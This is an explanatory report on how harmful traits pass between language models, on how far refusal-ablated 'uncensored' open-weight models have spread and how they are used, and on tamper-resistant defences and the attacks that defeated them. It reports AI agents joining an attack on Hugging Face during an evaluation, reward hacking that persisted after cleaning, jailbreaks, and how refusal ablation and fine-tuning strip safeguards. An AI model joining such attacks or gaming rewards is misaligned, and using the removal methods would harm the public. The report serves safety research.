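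METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had altered the agents' weights. The count doesn't show how many joined because of messages from other agents, since similar agents given similar tasks might make the same decision independently. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same agents without communication and count how many still attacked.

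Messages may carry traits as well as instructions. Askin and colleagues cite a study that found subliminal learning in conversations between agents. This is surprising because Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when they put their number sequences in a model's prompt. The two results may involve different mechanisms, since conversations contain ordinary language and agents can respond to each other over many turns.

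### How the routes compare

The differences matter most to someone trying to find where a behaviour came from, or to get rid of it.

| | Merged weights | Hidden traits in training data | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models must share | Architecture and usually a base model | Usually a base model, or very similar starting behaviour | Only a way to communicate |
| What passes on | Planted responses, weaker refusals | Preferences, misalignment | Instructions, and possibly traits |
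| How to stop it | Merge again without the bad model | Retrain from a clean copy, or use a well-behaved teacher | Remove the message and restart the agents |
| Evidence outside experiments | The studies here planted the behaviour themselves | Limited to tests in developers' own training pipelines | Agents joined a real attack, but the role of messages is uncertain |

Askin and colleagues cite evidence from training pipelines in work on reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by cheating instead of doing its task. Removing the examples of cheating from the training data did not remove the misalignment that appeared later. This is closer to ordinary practice than the experiments with owls and number sequences, because developers often train a new model on the successful attempts of an earlier one. Those attempts may look fine even if the earlier model was misaligned.

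The need for a shared base offers only limited protection. Many people build on the same open-weight model, so a published model may well share a base with a model that a stranger trains on its outputs or merges with it. The requirement also applies only to hidden traits. Training on openly harmful answers can teach a model to comply with harmful requests, whatever its base.

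## How far have models without safeguards spread, and what are they used for?

By March 2026, researchers had found about 3,500 uncensored models and more than 8,000 compressed copies of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. People have copied these models so widely that deleting an original often makes little difference. Researchers know much less about how people use them, because nobody monitors models that run on users' own computers. Visible applications include general chatbots, sexual role-play services and hacking tools, but few cases of misuse have firm evidence.

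### A survey by keyword

The most recent large survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company looked for models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for 55 terms associated with uncensored models, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 repositories, the pages where people share a model's files. The company then used GPT-5 to sort the repositories by type and reject about 30 percent as irrelevant.

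That left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets. A model counted as an original if somebody had deliberately changed its safety behaviour, for example by refusal ablation or fine-tuning, and as a copy if somebody had only compressed an existing uncensored model to make it easier to run.

These totals depend on GPT-5's judgement. Nobody compared its decisions with human reviewers', and 10a Labs did not measure how many repositories GPT-5 misclassified or how many uncensored models the search missed. Names can also mislead. In July 2026, after the survey ended, Multiverse Computing announced in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) that it had removed built-in restrictions on certain topics from the two models. It says it kept their refusals of harmful requests. A keyword search would pick up both models, although neither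 fits the usual meaning of "uncensored".

The survey found that new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month after a free tool that automates refusal ablation appeared in November 2025. Before then, ablating refusals required some understanding of a model's internal workings. The number of accounts publishing originals grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About half the people who used the tool published more than one model, compared with about a quarter to a third of those who used fine-tuning.

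The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 55 percent of new originals in November and 54 percent in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout, people were still publishing about 155 originals a month by other or unidentified methods, well above the earlier rate of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because the method is unknown for 21 percent of all originals. But some of the tool's users would have removed refusals another way if it had not existed.

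Most of the models are fairly small. Those with 3 to 8 billion weights, which a good home computer can run, made up 41 percent of the total. Meta's Llama was the most common starting point among Western models, and Alibaba's Qwen among Chinese ones. The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent at the start of 2024 to between 43 and 55 percent from the spring of 2025 onwards. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's general popularity among people who modify models, and found no sign that they preferred Chinese models for making uncensored versions.

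### A survey by descent

Model pages often omit information about safeguards. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this information from related models and datasets. They drew a graph linking each model or dataset to those it was built from. A model built from an uncensored one and fine-tuned on toxic text was probably uncensored too, regardless of how its page described it.

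The researchers trained a neural network to make these inferences. For each item in the graph, the network combined the item's description with those of its neighbours, and learned how much weight to give each neighbour. They trained it on 1,218 models labelled as uncensored, 1,218 labelled as safeguarded, and 171 labelled datasets. They then applied it to 17,104 models they had gathered by July 2025, and it classed 11,598 of them as uncensored.

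The network correctly classified almost 99 percent of the labelled models it had not seen in training, compared with 74 percent for a keyword search of the same descriptions. But the labels came from descriptions and directories, so the test shows that the network can predict what people claim about their models, not that the models will answer harmful requests. The method also still depended on keywords, because a keyword search had supplied most of the 17,104 candidates. It could easily have missed an uncensored model with an innocent name.

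Lin and colleagues therefore tested 84 of the models that the network had classed as uncensored. They sent each one 55 harmful requests and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored. The 84 were not a simple random sample, however. The team picked 12 models at random for each of four methods (fine-tuning, ablation, merging and compression), then added the models these had come from. Compressed models made up about 75 percent of the 11,598, but only 12 of the randomly picked models came from that group. A perfect result on 12 models is compatible with an error rate of up to about 22 percent, so the check is better evidence for the method than for the exact total.

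The tests also showed that "uncensored" models still refuse fairly often. They answered 69 percent of the requests on average, while safeguarded models answered 23 percent. They answered 89 percent of requests about malware, but only 40 percent of those about adult content. Another survey, published by Sokhansanj in September 2025 and cited by 10a Labs, found a compliance rate of 74 percent. FAR.AI got at least 98 percent from several models that it ablated itself, so many published models seem to keep more of their safety training than a careful experimenter would leave. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Lin and colleagues searched for 227 stock refusal phrases, a method that can miss harmful answers.

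### Why the totals differ

News reports have added other figures. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals ablated, compared with about 600 in 2024. The same month, The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, summarised a Financial Times investigation in which the author of the automated tool said that people had used it to make over 3,500 models. These are the main counts:

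| Source of the count | Data up to | Total | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, about 75 percent of them compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 | Uncensored models in Hugging Face repositories |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, plus copies, merged models and datasets |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as ablated |
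| The tool's author | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models he says people made with his tool |

Much of the difference between the two surveys' counts comes from copies. Suppose one person ablates a model and publishes it, two others publish compressed versions, and a fourth merges it with another model. Hugging Face now has four repositories, but only one person has removed any refusals. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' count is about 2,950 models, and 10a Labs' count from eight months later is about 4,020 originals and merged models. These figures look reasonably consistent.

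NPR's figure is probably also high because it includes copies. It covers only one method of removing refusals, yet it is nearly twice the number of originals that 10a Labs found for all methods two months earlier. NPR didn't report whether its figure includes compressed copies. Lin and colleagues found only 548 ablated models in July 2025 because they put compressed versions in a separate category.

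The figure of 3,500 is the tool author's own claim and is harder to check. At the rates that 10a Labs reported, people would have made roughly 830 original models with the tool by early March. Compressed copies and two more months of growth could account for much of the difference.

The surveys also define an uncensored model differently. 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards someone had intentionally removed. Lin and colleagues included any model that lacked proper safeguards, even if it had never had safety training. One of these was Mistral AI's base model Mistral 7B, the most popular model in their collection, with over 19 million downloads.

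Models like this one strongly affect the download figures. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Five of the ten most popular models were plain base models, which accounted for about 50 million downloads, or 28 percent of the total. People use base models for research and as a starting point for ordinary products, so these downloads are poor evidence of demand for models that don't refuse.

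#### What a download measures

Even for a truly uncensored model, the number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request to its server for a model's files. Automated tests, bots and repeat downloads by the same person all raise the total. The count can also be too low, since a company may download a model once and then offer it to thousands of customers.

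Download counts can overstate how much old models are used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's complete download records and found that outdated software keeps loading models from before 2023 that hardly anybody uses. To correct for this, the study counted at most one download per user per day and, for many of its results, ignored downloads more than a year after a model's creation. Lin and colleagues used the site's ordinary figures. Four of the five base models on their top-ten list come from a family that was on Hugging Face by March 2022, so automatic downloads may have inflated the totals.

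The tool's author also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it more than 13 million times. If his figure is right, that is less than 1 percent of the about 2 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand recorded for some 1,500 leading open models by March 2026. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods.

### How copies outlast the original

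People who ablate or fine-tune a model usually publish it at full precision, in a file too large for many home computers. Others then compress it and publish the smaller version under their own accounts, often in several formats for different kinds of computer. Compression does not restore the model's refusals. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72 percent for the models they were made from.

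Each copy is a complete model that works without the original, so copies under other accounts remain even if the original's author deletes it or Hugging Face removes it. Some also reach other websites. Lin and colleagues searched five other model-sharing platforms for the same authors and model names, and found 3,826 of the 11,598 models they studied, or 33 percent, on at least one of them. Two platforms held nearly all of these. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss renamed copies. Nobody can count the files that people have saved on their own machines.

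10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but the number varies widely. One account had published 192 originals, from which other people made about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that account, the overall average falls to about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those could still remove it from public view.

Only 24 percent of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies. Most accounts that published originals, 61 percent, published just one model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of all the copies. One of the three takes public requests for models to compress and has received about 3,000.

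Most of this copying is done openly, and much of it is routine. Longpre and colleagues describe groups that compress and repackage popular models for home users. One such group accounted for 16 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Uncensored models made up 6, 74 and 80 percent of the output of the three largest copiers in the 10a Labs survey. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, another version of the NPR story, points out that the sites where people get these models are not black markets. After US lawmakers saw a demonstration of ablated models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that such material was available on "kind of the black market".

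Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 of the models that Lin and colleagues found, or 16.5 percent, as unsuitable for some audiences. The researchers treat this mark as a sign that a model broke the site's content policy. But the mark is only a warning, and people could still download these models.

After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three biggest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models. 10a Labs says these models persist elsewhere, which is likely, but it doesn't say how many it found. Its argument would be stronger if it had taken a sample of the deleted models and checked how many were still available after a month or a year.

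### What people build with them

To see how people use uncensored models, 10a Labs also searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing computer code. It found 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model, recommended one or chose one by default. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. The search also found 92 programs for sexual role-play or stories.

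GPT-5 classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious class covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also a very broad category, any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. Cybersecurity tools, malware generators and sexual programs totaled 358, so at least 53 of the 411 malicious applications were something else.

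The survey had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents with an uncensored model would count as ambiguous, even if its developer had picked the model only because it was easy to install.

Lin and colleagues ran a smaller search and found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two security professionals read the code and instructions of each candidate and identified 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of these harmless in purpose. Only 14, or 6 percent, offered what the study considered a malicious service, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or stories. The growth of hacking tools after mid-2025 may partly explain why the other team's figure was 25 percent, but the two teams also used different definitions and different kinds of reviewer. Neither figure reliably estimates how much use is criminal.

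Most of the programs also seem to have few users. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 GitHub stars (roughly equivalent to "likes") in total, or about seven each. A program with seven stars may be a small project that only its author ever ran. But criminals have no reason to advertise, so the most harmful programs may never appear on GitHub.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began in mid-2025, before the automated ablation tool appeared. 10a Labs links it to a separate site where developers can install a compressed model with a single command, and 43 percent of the applications mentioned that site in their instructions. The explanation is plausible, but applications built on ordinary models may have increased at the same time for the same reason, and 10a Labs doesn't compare the two.

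#### Websites and criminal forums

Commercial websites show more clearly what people will pay for. Lin and colleagues started with 853 AI services that advertised uncensored content and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to generate text. They were able to identify the underlying models for 65 of those, using settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, and 52 of the 65 used at least one open uncensored model. Sexual role-play was by far the most common offering, found on 37 services, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 71 percent of the 52 also offered closed or safeguarded models, so customers were not always using an uncensored one.

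One of the role-play services had over 14,000 active users, according to its own discussion site. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for a subscription, a minimum for the number of paying customers. 404 Media had earlier reported that data stolen from the service included prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service bans such prompts and had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found that some users were evading the ban.

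They also collected 16,106 posts from three forums popular with criminals and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications. In most of the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a private chatbot instead of paying for a criminal one. Some sellers claimed that their services ran on an early open model that had never had safety training, so there was none to remove.

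### Cases of misuse

A count of applications shows what people could do with uncensored models, but there is much less evidence of what they have done, and its strength varies greatly from case to case.

In August 2026 the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a criminal forum for a chatbot that would answer requests without moral restrictions, for $35 to $75 a month. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control somebody else's computer remotely, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code. The seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion weights. Sophos couldn't confirm that, and thought, with low confidence, that the service used a version of Qwen. This is good evidence that somebody was selling a chatbot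 that writes malware on request, but weak evidence that the chatbot was a modified open model. The article mentions no customers or victims.

Sellers of such services have good reason to exaggerate. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026), describes another chatbot that its owners marketed to criminals as having no filters. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a mainstream closed model. It would therefore have been wrong to count the service as an uncensored model based on its advertising.

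The case with the firmest evidence also involved a jailbreak rather than a change to a model's weights. A Chinese court sent six people to prison for more than three years each for running a service that produced obscene material. According to Global Times' *Six jailed in China for using AI 'jailbreak' restrictions*, they used carefully written prompts to get past the model's restrictions, and their customers paid about $24,000 and generated more than 370,000 images. The court established the facts, and none of the defendants appealed.

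Evidence about terrorism consists mainly of what people say online. WXXI News reports that the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist groups, found a message in a pro-Islamic State chat room from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The story doesn't identify the model or say whether its answer was correct or whether the person took any further step. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted AI help with scam calls and another directed them to the automated ablation tool. It doesn't say whether the first user followed the advice.

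Child sexual abuse material is a more established problem. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, October 2026) reported that partly or fully open-source AI models had led to a major surge in such material online. That claim covers AI models of every kind, so we can't tell from it how much of the surge came from language models. The evidence from the role-play service is more specific, though the service also sold access to closed models.

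None of these cases includes an identified victim of a fraud, computer attack or act of violence carried out with the help of an uncensored language model. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because police who find a phishing message or a piece of malware usually can't tell which model wrote it, and the person who ran the model at home may have kept no record.

### A commercial service, and the case for legitimate use

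Until recently, anyone who wanted to use a powerful uncensored model needed enough computing power to run it. At the end of August 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto began selling access to an ablated version of GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reports that the company promotes the model for offensive hacking, security testing and tests of AI agents. The company says the model keeps all the original's skills, but Gizmodo cites no independent test of this. The company also told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

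This case fits a warning from Tse and colleagues that one capable group could modify a large model and put it online for everyone else. According to SC Media's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, customers can reach the model through a web browser, and the company had not yet introduced robust checks on who they are. A hosted service is safer than a download in one respect, because the company can see misuse and close an account, though how much this helps depends on how carefully the company monitors use.

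The company argues in its defence that people who protect computer systems need to imitate attackers and can't do so with a model that keeps refusing. This argument has some merit, because a security tester may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and the request looks the same as a criminal's. Many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model that came out in June 2026, complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. SC Media reports that security firms disagree about the new service. Some find uncensored models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

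Models without safeguards have other legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. Researchers need uncensored models to measure the safety gap. A journalist might want answers on a subject that a model's developer has restricted. A large part of the demand seems to come from adults who want sexual fiction or role-play, which may break a website's rules without harming anyone.

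We can't tell from the surveys how common each use is. A cybersecurity program on GitHub could belong to a student, a professional tester or a thief, and the code may be identical. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a critic of the new service, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Even someone who accepts the company's case for serving defenders might reasonably ask why it doesn't first check that its customers are defenders.

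### How much harm do they add?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated ablation tool, told NPR that an AI model processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. If he is right, removing a model's refusals adds little harm, because the information was already available.

To judge how much harm uncensored models add, we have to compare what people achieve with them to what they would have achieved without them. Suppose 1,000 people ask an uncensored model for help with a fraud, and 400 succeed. If 300 of those would have succeeded with a search engine or an ordinary chatbot, the model added 100 frauds. A survey of downloads or applications can't distinguish those 100 from the other 300. Weidmann and his critics in the same story disagreed about whether the number is small or large, but neither side offered evidence.

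How much a language model adds to a search engine probably depends on the task. It adds little when somebody wants a single fact that appears in textbooks, such as how a poison acts, and more when they need an answer that fits their own circumstances. A search engine can find an article about phishing, but a language model can write a different message for each of a thousand victims, in a language the criminal doesn't speak. It can also read a faulty program and explain what is wrong with it.

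People without an uncensored model can use safeguarded models as well as search engines. The safeguarded models that Lin and colleagues tested answered almost a quarter of harmful requests without any jailbreak. They answered 30 percent of malware requests, while uncensored models answered 89 percent. Removing the refusals made a large difference, but many requests would have succeeded anyway. The tests of GLM-5.2 suggested that the difference may be close to zero for developing exploits. It is larger in biology, where well-trained models refuse much more reliably.

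Criminals can also jailbreak a closed model, which will usually be more capable than an open one. The service that resold access to Grok did this, but a provider can block the jailbreak or close the account. Help Net Security notes that a model without safeguards gives sellers more control and stays useful for longer. An uncensored model may therefore offer a criminal reliability and privacy more than new knowledge. For example, a person planning an attack who would be afraid to ask a monitored chatbot for help could ask a model on a laptop instead.

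The comparison with a search engine doesn't apply to material that is harmful in itself, such as a sexual story about a child, because the harm doesn't depend on the user learning anything. An uncensored model adds directly to the amount of such material, except where the user would have produced it another way.

Hunter is most concerned that ablated models encourage users who plan violence. He told NPR that some responded cheerfully to a plan to make a bomb and praised the idea, and he fears the effect on someone with no other company. A search engine doesn't praise a user's plans. But Hunter was describing what he observed, and a jailbroken model might be just as enthusiastic. Researchers could run the same simulated conversations with an ablated model and a jailbroken copy of the original, and compare how often each encourages violence.

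Little of this has been measured systematically. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) observes that hundreds of public tests measure what AI models can do, while almost none measure whether they are safe. A useful experiment would give volunteers a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, such as breaking into a practice network. One group would have a search engine, another a safeguarded model, and a third the same model with its refusals removed. The benefits of uncensored models need a similar comparison, because a security tester gains little from one if a fine-tuned ordinary model would do the job equally well.

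Any result would apply only to models of similar ability. Many of the uncensored models in the surveys have fewer than 8 billion weights and make frequent mistakes, which limits how much they can help a criminal. The hosted version of GLM-5.3 is far more capable, and its users don't need to know how to run a model.

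## Which technical defences survive further training?

Of the defences researchers have tested, leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data has survived the most further training. Models built this way resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Most defences added after pretraining have failed within a few hundred steps, and two well-known ones failed when other researchers repeated the original attacks. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers has more options, because it controls how customers train the model.

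### Training that anticipates an attack

A developer can try to prepare a model for tampering before releasing it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which rehearses the attack during training. They start with a model that already does badly on a dangerous subject, because earlier training has scrambled the way it represents that subject internally. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, and measure how much the model recovers. They then adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack will achieve less, and repeat the process 750 times. The training reduces this quantity:

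total loss = λ₁ × recovery after simulated attacks + λ₂ × damage to ordinary abilities

The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to ruin the model, since a model that writes nonsense can't help anyone build a weapon.

The results depended heavily on how the team measured recovery. When they rewarded large errors on dangerous text, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. When they instead rewarded uncertainty, training the model to spread its predictions over many possible next tokens, the simulated attacks failed from beginning to end.

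Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. These are its scores on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25 percent:

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best of four other methods, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
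| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the version that protected biology, accuracy fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against a version designed to preserve refusals, compared with 72.5 percent against the ordinary Llama 3. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against attacks that used adapters and against some training settings that it had not been trained against.

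To build a defence called Representation Noising, or RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 so that its activations for harmful questions and answers looked like random noise in every layer. If the noise replaced the harmful information, an attacker would have nothing to recover. They reported that the model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but noted that more aggressive training could defeat the defence.

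### How small changes defeated both methods

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the published TAR and RepNoise models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original teams had claimed their models could resist.

The RepNoise team's code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2.

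They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to only about 45 percent. Over five runs, each attack's best score was above 60 percent, close to the original model's. The developers had run too few attempts to see how much the outcome varied, but they had not misreported anything, since their figures fell within the range of the new results.

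Qi and colleagues then examined why TAR sometimes worked. Fine-tuning the protected model began with extremely large changes to the weights, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn the subject. When they used standard methods to keep the early steps stable, the attack succeeded consistently. TAR's developers had chosen their measure of recovery to avoid this kind of early, temporary protection, but their choice seems to have worked only against the attacks they simulated during training.

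Neither RepNoise nor TAR had removed the harmful information. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on harmless biology text restored most of its score on hazardous biology. That text didn't contain the dangerous facts, so the model must have kept them. An early version of TAR showed some of this knowledge without further training. It scored about 25 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, but more than 45 percent when they asked the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this problem but became overly cautious about harmless biology.

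Qi and colleagues also criticise averaging results across attacks. A safeguard that withstands 25 attacks and fails against one will have an excellent average score, but an attacker only needs the one that works. TAR's developers had found that an adapter largely broke it, but the average obscured this result.

More recent tests have avoided fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* took models with defences against harmful fine-tuning and either applied refusal ablation or supplied the first words of a compliant answer. Attacks that had succeeded less than 10 percent of the time then succeeded 16 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the defence and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because a person who runs a model at home can manipulate its prompts or activations for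 much less money than fine-tuning it would cost.

Developers often claim that their defences resist training on thousands of harmful examples, but the best results in tests by outsiders are only around several hundred training steps, according to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse methods that try to make a trained model forget a subject. These defences could still improve, and they may already stop some careless or inexperienced attackers.

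### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the material. The most thorough published test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological threats from the data for some of them.

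The filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from specialist biology papers. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the others. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

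O'Brien and colleagues adapted the WMDP biology test because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to assign a probability to each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version.

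The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text, using adapters in two runs and retraining all the weights in two others. Each attack took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RepNoise, scrambles a finished model's activations for harmful text.

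The filtering had no measurable effect on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, a much better result than TAR's loss of 10.6 points. However, the stricter filter discarded about 8 percent of all pretraining documents, many of them harmless, so a biologist might still find the model less useful.

The result warrants caution because the same team built and attacked the models, as TAR's developers had done. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped enlarging the training run once the unfiltered version reached 50 percent on the public biology test. A larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject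 more in larger models, though their largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

#### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Filtering had kept the models from learning the facts in training, but filtering can't remove a model's ability to use text in a prompt without making the model useless.

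O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. This is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a project that requires finding and combining many papers, where a model could save a beginner a lot of work. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical information better than beginners, and suggest that a model ignorant of biology might also search badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

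Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied summaries, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But when the team fine-tuned the models before supplying the summaries, every combination of defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous biology test. They suspect that even false biology texts made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

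According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when the unwanted ability depends on a whole field of technical knowledge. It does little to prevent toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, probably because a model can write an insult using words it learned from harmless text. Hacking is harder to filter because attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing one. Filtering can also fail in a subject where it should work. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

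*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is a blunt tool for information with both good and bad uses, but considers it safer than relying on the weak safeguards available after pretraining. It suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users, while an open-weight developer could release only the filtered version.

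#### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The most promising result of 2026 comes from *DETER*, in which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also, at intervals throughout pretraining, trained the model to make worse predictions about medical text. These extra steps changed the weights in the direction that increases prediction errors, the opposite of ordinary training.

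They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion weights, the model needed more than 20 times as many tokens as one protected by filtering alone. The suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their model had 1 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The factor of 20 also can't simply be multiplied by the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different models, subjects and definitions of success. Still, the experiment suggests that the timing of suppression matters a great deal. TAR and RepNoise were attempts to suppress knowledge that a model already had, whereas Glarou and Jaggi intervened while the model was first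 being trained.

### Defences for a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for customers controls the training, so it doesn't need a safeguard that survives every possible kind of training. Huang and colleagues say its defences should keep the model safe while letting it learn the customer's task about as well as it would without them. They consider accidents more common than attacks, because many customers don't or can't check their data for harmful material.

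One defence restricts how much further training can change the opening words of a model's answers, where much of its safety training seems to be concentrated. In the experiment described earlier, this preserved nearly all of Llama 2's refusals through training on harmful examples. It can therefore help against deliberate attacks as well as accidents, provided that the customer can't switch it off. It wouldn't protect against a model that begins an answer safely and turns harmful later.

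The provider can also mix safety examples, such as harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. Huang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning makes a model worse at predicting the safe answers from its earlier training and better at predicting harmful answers, including ones it has never seen. Safety examples directly counter only the first effect, and a determined attacker can upload enough harmful data to outweigh them, so they are mainly a defence against accidents. They also need testing, because the wrong safety data can make a model less safe, as happened with the Llama 2 model trained on mathematics.

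Screening the data catches harmful examples that a customer included by mistake. It is much weaker against a deliberate attacker, who can choose examples that look harmless. It would also miss accidental damage from data that really is harmless. A screen that checks one example at a time can't detect a trait spread across thousands of number sequences.

Testing the finished model is useful whatever the customer intended, because the provider examines the model's behaviour instead of the training data. The provider has to test safety separately from the customer's task. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to classify film reviews, using data with varying amounts of harmful material. As the harmful share rose, the model gave more harmful answers, but its accuracy on film reviews hardly changed. A safety test would have revealed the problem, although it would miss a backdoor unless a test question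 happened to contain the trigger.

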